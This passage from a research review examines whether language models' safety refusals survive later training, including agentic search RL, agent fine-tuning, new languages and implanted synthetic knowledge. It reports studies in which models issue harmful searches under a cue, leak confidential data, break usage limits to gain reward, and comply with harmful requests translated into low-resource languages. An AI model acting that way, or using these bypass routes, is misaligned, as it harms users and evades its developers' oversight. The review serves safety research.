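Smaller models in the same families were much less affected. With the consistency instruction, GPT-5.4 nano chose unsafe steps 7% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 14% and GPT-5.4 mini 22%. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that larger models are better at picking up a pattern from context and continuing it, which makes them good at long tasks but also makes them continue harmful patterns. If so, improving that skill could make a model less safe even if it kept everything it learned in safety training.

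The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Models in one family differ in training as well as ability, so comparing them doesn't hold training fixed the way testing one model with and without a tool does. The ordering isn't perfect, as Sonnet was affected slightly more than the larger Opus. A second experiment with the same condition gave about 70% for Opus instead of 91%, and 5% for GPT-5.4 mini instead of 22%. The models only named a choice from a list, with reasoning switched off where possible, and never saw the consequences of one action before taking the next.

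## Does refusal survive training to use tools and act as an agent?

Developers who want a good agent usually train the model to use tools instead of just connecting tools to a finished model. The resulting agent could be less safe because it has the tools, because it has learned to use them, or simply because it was trained further. The most useful comparison is therefore between models with and without this training that have the same tools.

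### How a model learns to search

Search is the most common tool in this kind of training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 training frameworks, and ten of them included it. The model gets a factual question, reasons in writing and can then write a search query. Software runs the search and adds the top results to the text. The model reasons again, and searches again if necessary, before giving a final answer. One trained model was asked who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where a certain politician's party operates. It searched for the politician, learned that the party was Mexican, and then searched for the Mexican election.

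The reward depends mostly on the final answer. Yang and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer in the required format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0.3 for a wrong answer if the right one appeared in the pages the model found. RL then trains the model only on the text it wrote, not on the search results.

All the training questions are harmless, so nothing in the reward discourages harmful searches. The most rewarded habit is searching for exactly what the user asked. Given a harmful request, a safety-trained model often searches for something related instead, such as the legal consequences of the act.

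### Intact refusals, unsafe searches

Yang and colleagues trained three Qwen-2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion. They used two RL methods: PPO, in which a second network predicts how well an attempt should score, and GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. They then gave the models harmful requests from four benchmarks. A judge model rated how firmly each reply refused, how safe the whole answer was, and how safe each search query was, all on a scale where 100 is safest.

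On plain requests, training barely changed refusal when the models searched a local copy of Wikipedia. The trained 7-billion-weight Qwen scored 92.5 and the untrained one 91.8, while the trained Llama scored 97.1 and the untrained one 96.2. With Google, the trained Qwen scored somewhat lower, at 91.1 against 95.8 for the untrained one.

The researchers then used a short cue to get the model to search before it could refuse. When asked about money laundering, the untrained Qwen made one safe search and stopped. The trained model made three harmful searches, each on a different step of the crime.

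The paper's headline result is a drop in search safety of up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama relative to the untrained models. But these percentages match the drop in the trained models' own scores when the cue was added, from 72.3 to 22.7 for Qwen and from 37.5 to 11.4 for Llama. The untrained models also did badly with the cue, scoring 37.0 and 22.5. The PPO-trained models scored about 30 and 18, averaged over both kinds of search and the cues that put the search first. Training therefore seems to have lowered these scores by only 5 to 7 points, though the two sets of scores may not cover exactly the same cues. Yang and colleagues report larger losses with GRPO.

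Over 200 steps of GRPO, the models gradually became more accurate on factual questions and less safe in their searches under the cue. Each of the 16 combinations of model, RL method and search engine had only one training run, so the consistent pattern across them is better evidence than any one figure.

### A direction for harmful searches

To explain the loss, Yang and colleagues looked at the models' activations when a search begins. For Qwen, they took the average difference between harmful requests with and without the cue. For Llama, they compared harmful with harmless requests. Shifting the untrained models' activations along the direction each comparison gave raised search safety from 36.1 to 64.5 for Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 for Llama. After 200 steps of RL, the activations were about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end of this direction as in the untrained models.

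In Qwen, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that controls refusal, which would explain how training can change what a model searches for without changing its refusals. Puzzlingly, adding the direction to the activations made searches safer, even though the team had defined it as pointing towards harmful searches.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward = task reward − λ × max(0, ĥ · d̂)

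Here d̂ is the harmful direction, ĥ is the activation of a frozen copy of the original model as the search begins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product is positive when the activation points towards the harmful end. Even with harmless training questions, it was positive for about 10% of Qwen's searches and 14% of Llama's, which was enough for the models to learn from. The penalty added only 0.3% to the computation and barely affected accuracy.

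After 200 steps with the penalty, search safety under the cue was 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, slightly above the untrained models. The remedy therefore undid the damage from training but left the original weakness in place. The team also tried penalizing a random direction, which did not help, but that penalty never took effect in about 30,000 searches, so the test shows little about whether the particular direction matters. The team did not test the remedy against other attacks.

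### Separating the search engine from the training

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison, without any special cue. They tested the same Qwen model as a plain chatbot, as an agent that could search Wikipedia but hadn't been trained to, and as an agent trained to search. The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, and trivia questions measured the gain in skill.

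| Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful answers | Trivia questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| Search, no search training | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Search, after PPO | 36.3% | 54.9% |
| Search, after GRPO | 20.0% | 54.7% |
| Search, after PPO with safety rewards | 0.2% | 54.9% |

Connecting the search engine raised harm by 13 points, and PPO training raised it by another 9. GRPO training also taught the agent to search well but left it safer than before training, so learning this skill does not have to weaken refusal.

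This seems to contradict the finding by Yang and colleagues that GRPO does more damage than PPO. The settings may explain the difference. Both teams penalized the model for drifting from its original behaviour, but Zhan and colleagues set the GRPO penalty at 0.05, compared with 0.001 in the other study, and added another stabilizing term. One study also measured final answers, while the other measured search queries under a cue. The GRPO agent's safe answers were also less helpful, averaging 1.96 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.19 before training.

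After training with PPO, the agent searched more often, and more of its searches were unsafe. Across all the agents tested, the correlation between unsafe searches and harmful answers was 0.75. Blocking unsafe queries reduced harmful answers only from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents reduced them only to 35.2%.

The safety rewards in the last row worked much better. Zhan and colleagues mixed about 12,000 harmful requests into the 79,000 trivia questions, rewarded answers that were safe and helpful, and scored each search query separately. Much of the gain came from the agent searching less. It searched on 4.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 68.6% after ordinary PPO.

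### Learning from demonstrations

Developers can also train agents by supervised fine-tuning on records of successful tasks. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) did this with harmless web-browsing and coding tasks. They measured ability on standard web tasks and on text-based household tasks that the model solves by writing code. To test safety, they built WebDojo, a set of mock websites where an agent might buy illegal goods or post abuse, and used RedCode-Exec, whose tasks include deleting critical system files.

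| Model and domain | Harmless tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
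| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but not always because it refused fewer. Before training, GLM refused only two of the 63 harmful web tasks but completed just 17, because it failed at most of the others. After training, it refused three and completed 34. Qwen refused eight web tasks after training, up from two, but completed 36, up from nine. Like the model in the Tarn example, both were already mostly willing to do harmful tasks, and training made them better at completing them.

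Llama's refusals fell more clearly, from 20 of the harmful web tasks before training to five afterwards. They also fell in coding. It is unclear whether the coding training weakened safety without adding skill, because the comparison table shows no gain in coding ability, but elsewhere the paper gives the fine-tuned coding agent a success rate of 84.3%.

The starting refusal rates were low partly because the web agent's instructions told it to "try your best not to reject user's demand". Each model faced the same setup before and after fine-tuning, so the comparison shows that fine-tuning changed its behaviour. But Hahm and colleagues had no comparison model with the same amount of training on other tasks, so the results can't show whether learning to act as an agent weakened refusal more than other training would have.

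Much of the lost refusal seems recoverable. Before fine-tuning, Llama began every refusal on WebDojo with "I cannot", and fine-tuning made it much more likely to open by starting on the task. When the researchers put "I can't" at the start of each reply, the agent refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Their method, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better opening. In each of 20 rounds, a language model proposes five openings, and PING scores each by how many harmless tasks the agent completes and how many harmful ones it refuses. PING raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on the web and 45 in coding, while success on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8 points.

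### Harmless-looking training data

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tests whether developers can avoid trouble by removing every harmful step from an agent's training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 invented records of agents at work, which were used to train Llama 3.3 70B. In the adversarial version, an agent clears obstacles in harmful ways, for example by lowering the priority of another program so that its own task runs faster. A second version had the same records with the harmful steps removed, and a third had records that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start.

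Dixit then placed each model in a simulated scenario in which it could leak confidential information, and ran the scenario 1,000 times.

| Training data | Leaking |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Adversarial records | 24.9% |
| Adversarial records, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless records by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmless records by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

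Filtering made essentially no difference. Dixit calls this phantom transfer and suggests that the adversarial disposition is spread through the whole record, in the choice or order of tools, rather than contained in the harmful steps. The result resembles earlier distillation experiments in which student models picked up unsafe habits from a teacher's filtered work, except that here a different model wrote the data under instructions to be adversarial.

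The controls support part of this account. ToolACE matched the other datasets in size but raised leaking by only 2.7 points, so ordinary tool-use training explains little of the rise. But the filtered and harmless versions differ in their mix of tools and in the instructions Gemini wrote them from, as well as in hidden intent, so hidden intent may not be the cause. The harmless records also more than tripled leaking without any adversarial instructions, which Dixit links to the model that wrote them.

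The effect was narrow, as none of the models schemed in the other scenarios Dixit tried and blackmail stayed below 3%. The main tests also used only one prompt each. General knowledge did not fall after training, but Dixit did not measure whether the models became better agents, so the results are evidence about training data more than about a capability jump. The records imitate what an agent would do during RL, and RL itself might have a different effect.

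### When breaking a rule earns more reward

Search training never rewards a harmful act directly, but some agent tasks do, because the quickest way to finish a job may break a rule. Shen (2026) built tasks like this in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, all of which an agent could complete within the rules. In one, the agent processes jobs on its own computer or through an outside service. The instructions limit how often it may use the service, but the software doesn't enforce the limit, so the agent can get more work done by making extra calls.

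Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-weight model, with a reward based only on the work completed. Under the limit, its real output rose from 0.675 to 0.908 on a scale where 1 is everything done. The model broke the limit and earned more than any rule-following strategy could in 12.5% of attempts before training and 70.8% after. When the limit was higher, training simply made the model better at its job, raising output from 0.834 to 0.999. A developer who looked only at completed work would have seen progress in both cases and missed the increase in rule-breaking.

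Shen's remedy subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward whenever the record of the agent's actions contains a violation. In theory, the best strategy is to follow the rules if

λ > best reward with a violation − best reward without one

A model trained this way from the start had no profitable violations, and its output with the higher limit was 0.965, so it gained most of the skill without the rule-breaking. Both models went through the same kind of RL on the same kind of task. The violations therefore came from which behavior was rewarded, and were not an inevitable result of the skill or the further training.

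The penalty only partly repaired a model that had already learned to break the rules. Even when rule-breaking was profitable in only a quarter of the training tasks, the model trained on work alone broke the service limit for profit in 97.9% of attempts after 128 updates.

### A case where safety lasted

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that most of the agents' safe behaviour survived helpfulness training, which Plaut had expected to destroy it. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks in which most requests are legitimate but carry risks. For example, a careless agent asked to free up disk space would delete important files.

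Plaut could not begin with safe models, because all 19 open models tested tended to act at the first opportunity instead of checking first. So Plaut gave four of them extra safety training and then trained them to be helpful, using preference tuning both times. The measure of persistence was

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) ÷ (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness only)

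A value of 1 would mean that helpfulness training cost nothing, and 0 that it wiped out all the gains. The result was 84%.

This is evidence against the view that any later training erases safety in agents, but the test was mild. Helpfulness rose only slightly in the second stage, so there was no capability jump, and the training method kept the model close to the safety-trained version. Across all the training combinations, models that scored higher on safety tended to score lower on helpfulness (R² = 0.77), even though the training data included behaviour that did well on both.

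Safety training can cause a much larger loss of capability. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning for agents cut Qwen3-4B's score on a multi-step tool-use benchmark from 64% to 17%. The developers of that safety training had measured little loss, but on easier tasks.

### Why an ordinary refusal test can miss the damage

Most refusal tests judge what a model writes to the user, but an agent can refuse in writing and still act on the request. In one test by Yang and colleagues, the researchers supplied a sentence of refusal and then had the trained Qwen model search. Its refusal score was 92.5, the same as on plain requests, but its safety score fell from 72.3 to 46.0 for searches and from 89.5 to 70.9 for whole answers. The 14-billion-weight Qwen scored 94.5 for refusal and 22.8 for search safety on plain harmful requests, without any such cue. The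 paper gives no matching search score for the untrained version, so training may not explain all of that gap.

Models can also look safe because they rarely act, which explained most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage in the tests by Cartagena and Teixeira. Training that makes a model quicker to use its tools removes this protection, and a chat test cannot detect the change because it includes no tools.

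General safety benchmarks can also miss important differences between models. In Dixit's experiment, scores for bias, toxicity and truthfulness fell by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models, whether they leaked information 7% of the time or 25%.

A model that seems repaired may still misbehave, but only in settings that resemble its earlier training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes attempts to fix models with emergent misalignment by training them on helpful, honest and harmless conversations. After 10,000 such examples, a GPT-4.1 model gave no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number when its instructions set it up for coding work.

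## Does refusal cover knowledge a model learns after safety training?

After safety training, a model can gain new facts as well as new abilities such as search and browsing. Suppose a model goes through safety training before it knows how to make a certain poison. Its developer later trains it on a large collection of chemistry papers, where it learns the recipe, and doesn't repeat the safety training. If a user then asks for the recipe, will the model refuse to give it?

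If the model learned to refuse whatever it recognises as harmful, its refusals should extend to the new recipe, just as Byrnes opposes a super-plague despite having no idea how to make one. If the model instead learned to refuse the topics and wordings that were common in its safety training, it may well share new knowledge that falls outside them.

Refusal also depends on the user's wording. A model that has never heard of X can refuse "How do I poison my neighbour with X?" because the question states the harm. "How much X dissolves in a cup of tea?" is dangerous only if X is a poison, and a model needs its new knowledge to recognise the danger. A model could therefore refuse every request that states the harm and still answer the question about tea.

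### Mismatched generalization

The pessimistic prediction is called mismatched generalization, a term from Wei and colleagues (2023). According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), they argued that a model's general abilities come from a huge amount of data and generalize well, while safety training uses much less data and tends to fit the patterns in that data. A model may therefore understand an unusual request that its safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues distinguished this from competing objectives, in which a request puts helpfulness in conflict with safety and the model favors helpfulness.

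Later tests on unfamiliar kinds of harm have had mixed results. *SafeSwitch* (2025) trained an added refusal component on harmful requests from one benchmark and tested it on requests from another. The model was still safer than the original, and training the component on both benchmarks made it safer still. Training on the benchmark with the wider variety of harms also generalized better. In Shen's agent experiments, a model that had learned to respect one overall usage limit also broke fewer rules when the limit applied to each account separately or when the instructions were worded differently.

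Safe behaviour may be harder to generalize than unsafe behaviour. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), language models learned to handle customer records by imitating either a safe or an unsafe agent. They imitated both kinds of agent about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour carried over to new tasks considerably less well. The same happened with a simulated drone.

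One reason may be that much refusal training teaches a single stock reply. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares how a model learns a fixed refusal, a fixed unrelated sentence and safe replies written for each request. Learning the fixed refusal looked much like learning the unrelated sentence, so the model may learn little about what makes a request harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method centred on the safety of the output. The newer method might help with knowledge that a model learns later, because an answer can be hazardous even when the request looks harmless.

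### The same harm in another language

Translation is a convenient test because it changes the form of a request but not its harm. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, including a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 complied 79% of the time with harmful requests translated into languages with little training text, compared with less than 15% of the time for widely used languages.

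Small open models still have this weakness. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three of them in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten well-represented languages but only 43.9% in six poorly represented ones, such as Swahili and Burmese. Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell least, from 94.5% to 70.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba and 92.0% in Tajik.

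*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran an older multilingual safety test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For every frontier model it tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap in unsafe answers between well and poorly represented languages was at most one percentage point. This could mean that refusal generalizes better in stronger models, or that developers now do safety training in more languages.

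Aziz and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They extracted a direction for harmfulness from the activations in the well-represented languages. The same direction separated harmful from harmless requests in most other languages, but harmful requests scored lower on it there and less often reached the range associated with refusal. Adding the direction to the activations often restored refusal. Ivanova found a deeper problem in Tajik and Bashkir, two of the languages with the least text, where harmful and harmless requests were poorly separated. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

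These experiments test thin coverage, though, and not later learning. The models had already met the languages in pretraining, before their safety training began.

### Teaching a model a new language

In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) came closer to testing this by teaching models new languages after safety training. They translated 52,000 harmless instruction-following examples into Newari, a language of Nepal with very little digital text. To rule out help from related languages, they made an artificial language by reversing every Newari word and replacing digits with symbols. They also invented a cipher that swaps each English letter for a Devanagari one. Preliminary tests suggested that their model, a small Llama 3, recognised none of the three before this training.

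They then trained a copy of the model on each language. They trained two more copies with translations between English and the new language making up 10% of the training data. The researchers translated the replies to harmful requests back into English, and GPT-4o judged them.

| Harmless training data | Unsafe answers to English requests | Unsafe answers to requests in the new language |
|---|---|---|
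| Newari | 32% | 44% |
| Reversed Newari | 28% | 65% |
| Devanagari cipher | 32% | 59% |
| Newari and translations | 44% | 49% |
| Reversed Newari and translations | 42% | 67% |

Refusal may have failed to extend to the new languages, or the extra training may have damaged it in every language. The higher rates in the new languages suggest that it failed to extend, but the rates in English suggest damage, since Llama's safety training covered English best. Upadhayay and Behzadan report no rate for Llama before the extra training, so the size of the damage is unknown. They also didn't train a comparison copy of Llama on the same amount of new English text, so the damage may have nothing to do with learning a language.

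The translations significantly increased unsafe answers in English and made little difference in the new languages, even though they might have been expected to help by linking each new language to English, the language of the safety training.

Tests on commercial models give somewhat clearer evidence that refusal can fail to extend to newly learned knowledge. After training on 4,000 harmless examples in a new language, a GPT-4o model gave unsafe answers to 31% of requests in that language and 7% in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to write in a new language purely from instructions and examples in its prompt, then gave unsafe answers to 57% of harmful requests in that language, compared with none in English. (The paper's table reverses the English figure, apparently by mistake.) Claude received no further training in this test, so training damage cannot explain its unsafe answers. However,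 the prompt pressed it to answer only in the new language, which may itself have weakened refusal.

Upadhayay and Behzadan used the logit lens, which shows the words a network would predict if it stopped at a given layer. They gave the Newari models 51 harmful "how to" questions and averaged over the first 100 word fragments of each answer. Newari words became likely only from about the 25th of 32 layers. In these late layers, English words had a higher probability in safe answers than in unsafe ones, from which they concluded that English acts as an anchor for safety. One of their results fits poorly with this conclusion. The Newari model that was also trained on translations leaned more towards English than the one that wasn't, but it gave more unsafe answers (47 out of 51, compared with 36).

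People who add languages to models for ordinary use face the same problem. *BYOL* (2026), which presents a method for doing this, merges the adapted model with the original. It reports that merging helps preserve the original model's behaviour on bias and toxicity in English, but suggests that it is unlikely to guarantee safety in the new language.

### Implanting invented hazards

A new language changes the form of almost everything a model reads and writes, so testing new knowledge alone requires a way to add facts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) studied a promising method called synthetic document fine-tuning. Experimenters first write a detailed description of a world where the fact to be added is true. A language model then plans, writes and revises thousands of documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The target model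 trains on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, predicting the next word as in pretraining. The web pages help stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations.

Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply Llama 3.3 70B absorbed such facts. They checked whether the model used a fact in related tasks, whether it defended the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resembled those for real knowledge. To test the false claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, for example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven. Facts taught through the documents often passed all three checks, while those introduced by persuasive prompts or direct edits to the weights did not.

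This worked better for more plausible facts. Invented events set after the model's training cutoff were easy to implant, as were believable false claims about recent events. A claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law was fragile. The model used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

An invented hazard should be among the easy cases, because nothing the model knows contradicts it. Imagine that a team makes up a mineral called velorite, which gives off a deadly gas when it touches vinegar. The documents would be geology papers, mining reports and accident investigations, and none of them would show anyone declining to explain velorite. After training, the team would confirm with harmless questions that the model knows about the gas. It would then ask:

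- for help with gassing a neighbour using velorite, which states the harm;
- how much velorite and vinegar to leave in a closed bedroom, which is harmful only in light of the new fact;
- whether that amount in a bedroom could hurt anyone, which tests whether the model recognises the danger.

As a control, a second copy of the model would learn from the same number of documents about a fictional, harmless mineral. The experiment would be safe to publish because velorite doesn't exist. Researchers who wanted to study real hazards could borrow an approach from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which measures dangerous knowledge through questions about its precursors, neighbours and components, so that the questions reveal little of it.

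The team would have to distinguish refusals made for safety reasons from those made because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. When Slocum and colleagues asked about recent events, the original Llama declined 50% of the time because the events came after its training data ended. The retrained model declined 20% of the time. That drop reflects new knowledge and is unrelated to safety.

Refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals for safety also overlap inside models. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of matched questions, each with one that a model can't answer, one that it shouldn't, and a harmless version of both. They compared activations on each refused question with its harmless version to find a direction for each kind of refusal. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their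 cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Learning a fact removes a model's reason to say "I don't know", and because the two kinds of refusal overlap this much, it might also weaken safety refusals. Nobody seems to have tested that.

Synthetic documents have limits as well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or gaming a training task for a high score, as compatible with good behaviour. They were meant to stop a model that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned more broadly, but they failed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tried to suppress a model's biological weapons knowledge with documents full of false biology, but these often increased its score on related knowledge. The researchers suspect that writing the documents without a coherent plan was part of the problem. A velorite test would be less demanding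 than either project because its documents need to teach only a single consistent fact.

### The studies that come closest

No published study seems to have added hazardous knowledge to a safety-trained model and then measured whether the model withheld it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) trained gpt-oss on biology and hacking tasks to see how dangerous it could become, but first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests.

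*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a way for a model to hold dangerous biological knowledge and still refuse to share it. The model trains on two versions of each hazardous question, one with a special marker before the dangerous answer and one with a refusal. Users never see the marker, so they get the refusal. This shows that knowledge and refusal can coexist, but it doesn't test whether refusal learned earlier extends to new knowledge, because the model learned to refuse the same questions whose answers it was learning.

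### Do behaviours attach themselves to tasks?

A small experiment on a related question, posted online as unfinished work, gives the pessimistic prediction some support. It tested whether a model that learns an ability while behaving in one way can still use it while behaving in another. The researchers trained models on two tasks at once, each with its own behaviour. For example, a model might learn a table-lookup puzzle while writing its answers in bold, and facts about events in 2024 while writing plainly. They then swapped the behaviours and measured the drop in performance.

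On these easy tasks, gpt-oss-120b performed almost as well when the researchers swapped bold for plain text or a hedging tone for a confident one. The gap was bigger when the model had learned facts while reasoning in steps and then had to answer immediately. On chess puzzles, the hardest task, there was a substantial gap even between bold and plain text. Performance with the swapped behaviour began to fall after about 5,000 training steps.

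A side effect more relevant to refusal was that the behaviours often became tied to the task and stopped following the instructions. A model might keep writing in bold on the task it had practised in bold, even when told to write plainly. In some runs, it ended up ignoring the swapped instruction every time. If refusal becomes tied to the topics in safety training in the same way, it won't appear with a new topic. A model that learns a subject from texts that always give the answer might even come to associate that subject with answering. This is only a hint, because bold text is very different from refusal and the experiment used supervised fine-tuning on simple tasks.

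### Recognising harm and refusing are different things

Both predictions assume that a model refuses for one reason, either because it recognises harm or because it recognises a topic. Research on model internals suggests that judging harm and refusing are separate steps. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction in a model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. When they pushed the activations for a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction, the model judged the instruction could cause harm. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make the model decline without changing its judgement.

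Further training can make a model stop refusing harmful requests even though it still recognises them as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely affected its internal representation of harm. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on 300 harmful examples, after which the models complied with 97–98% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. Simple classifiers, newly trained on each model's activations, could still tell harmful from harmless requests (scoring above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance), so the information survived, though perhaps not in its original form. Yong and Bach saw the same pattern in reasoning models that labelled a request harmful and then answered it.

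The sense of harm itself seems to be part general and part specific. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, measured a harm direction for each of 11 categories, such as malware or fraud, and a general one for all of them together. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

ṽ_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

Here v_c is the direction for category c, v̂_g is the general direction scaled to length 1, and ṽ_c is what remains. Adding the remainder for hate and violence or for adult content often made models judge harmless instructions as harmful. The remainders for malware and fraud had little effect, which suggests that models detect those harms mainly through the general signal. That is encouraging for new knowledge about hacking or scams, because a general signal should extend to it. Judging an instruction harmful did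 not guarantee refusal here either. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the remainder for hate and violence raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of the harmless instructions.

Refusal may depend on very little of what a model knows about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed OLMo-3-7B through its training checkpoints. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining and changed little in later training, but its refusal mechanism was mostly new. The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest precursor in the base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the model's own refusal direction stopped it from refusing, but removing the base model's did not.

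Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Moral judgements depended on a wide range of moral content, while refusal depended on little more than a single harm signal.

For velorite, these findings favour the optimistic prediction about recognising harm but the pessimistic one about acting on it. A model that learned about the gas would probably recognise a request to use it on a neighbour as harmful and refuse. If asked, it might also say that leaving velorite and vinegar in a closed bedroom could kill someone. But the plain question about amounts may not produce a strong enough harm signal to trigger refusal, just as translated requests often did not. The answer could also vary between model families, because Llama's refusals drew on broad moral content in Reblitz-Richardson's tests, while OLMo's did not.

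## Is safety lost because of the new ability, or because of any further training?

The experiment that taught Llama Newari had no comparison copy given different training, so nobody can tell whether learning the language weakened refusal or whether any further training would have done the same. Many of the experiments on reasoning and agents also lack one.

Harmless training can destroy a model's refusal of harmful requests while teaching it almost nothing. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on general instruction-following data can weaken a model's safety even when the data contain nothing explicitly harmful. Generic disruption is the safety loss that any further training would cause, whether or not the model gained an ability. To find out how a capability jump affects safety, researchers have to measure generic disruption and subtract it from the total safety loss.

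### A hundred ordinary examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how little training it takes for a model to lose safety. They used three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the released model, and the model after extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned each version on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They went through the data five times with 20 examples per update, which made only 25 updates. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, averaged over two runs.

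| Version of the model | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% → 75.4% | 7.3% → 63.6% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% → 85.7% | 0% → 72.4% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% → 59.6% | 0% → 67.5% |

Training on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, produced similar rates (64.5–79.6%). Training on 5,000 Alpaca examples instead of 100 left the rates between 58% and 75%, so nearly all the harm came from the first few updates. The rate for a Llama model that had learned refusal through preference tuning rose from 0% to 67.0%.

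Other learned abilities declined much less. After both models had learned to answer science exam questions, training on the same 100 Alpaca examples lowered Llama's score from 90.9% to 77.4% and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. In a similar test on knowledge of news articles, Llama lost 6.4 points and Qwen lost 1.5.

These losses are smaller, but Llama's are not trivial. The version that reached an ASR of 85.7% also fell from 66.5% to 52.5% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The training damaged the model in general, and refusal suffered most. Since the 100 examples taught no measurable skill, the damage is almost entirely generic disruption.

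### The route from harm to refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and that safety training mainly teaches it to respond to those representations with a refusal instead of an answer. In their account, further training leaves the representations in place but damages safety by disrupting their link to refusal.

Their evidence begins with how sensitive refusal is to small changes in each part of the network. For each block of weights, they computed

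F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing harmful request i, taken with respect to the weights in that block. The largest eigenvalue of F, which they use as a measure of sharpness, is high when a tiny change in the worst direction would greatly alter the refusal. Safety training had lowered it roughly a hundredfold in most layers. After the 100 examples, it rose 11.2-fold in the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for the same measurement on science answers.

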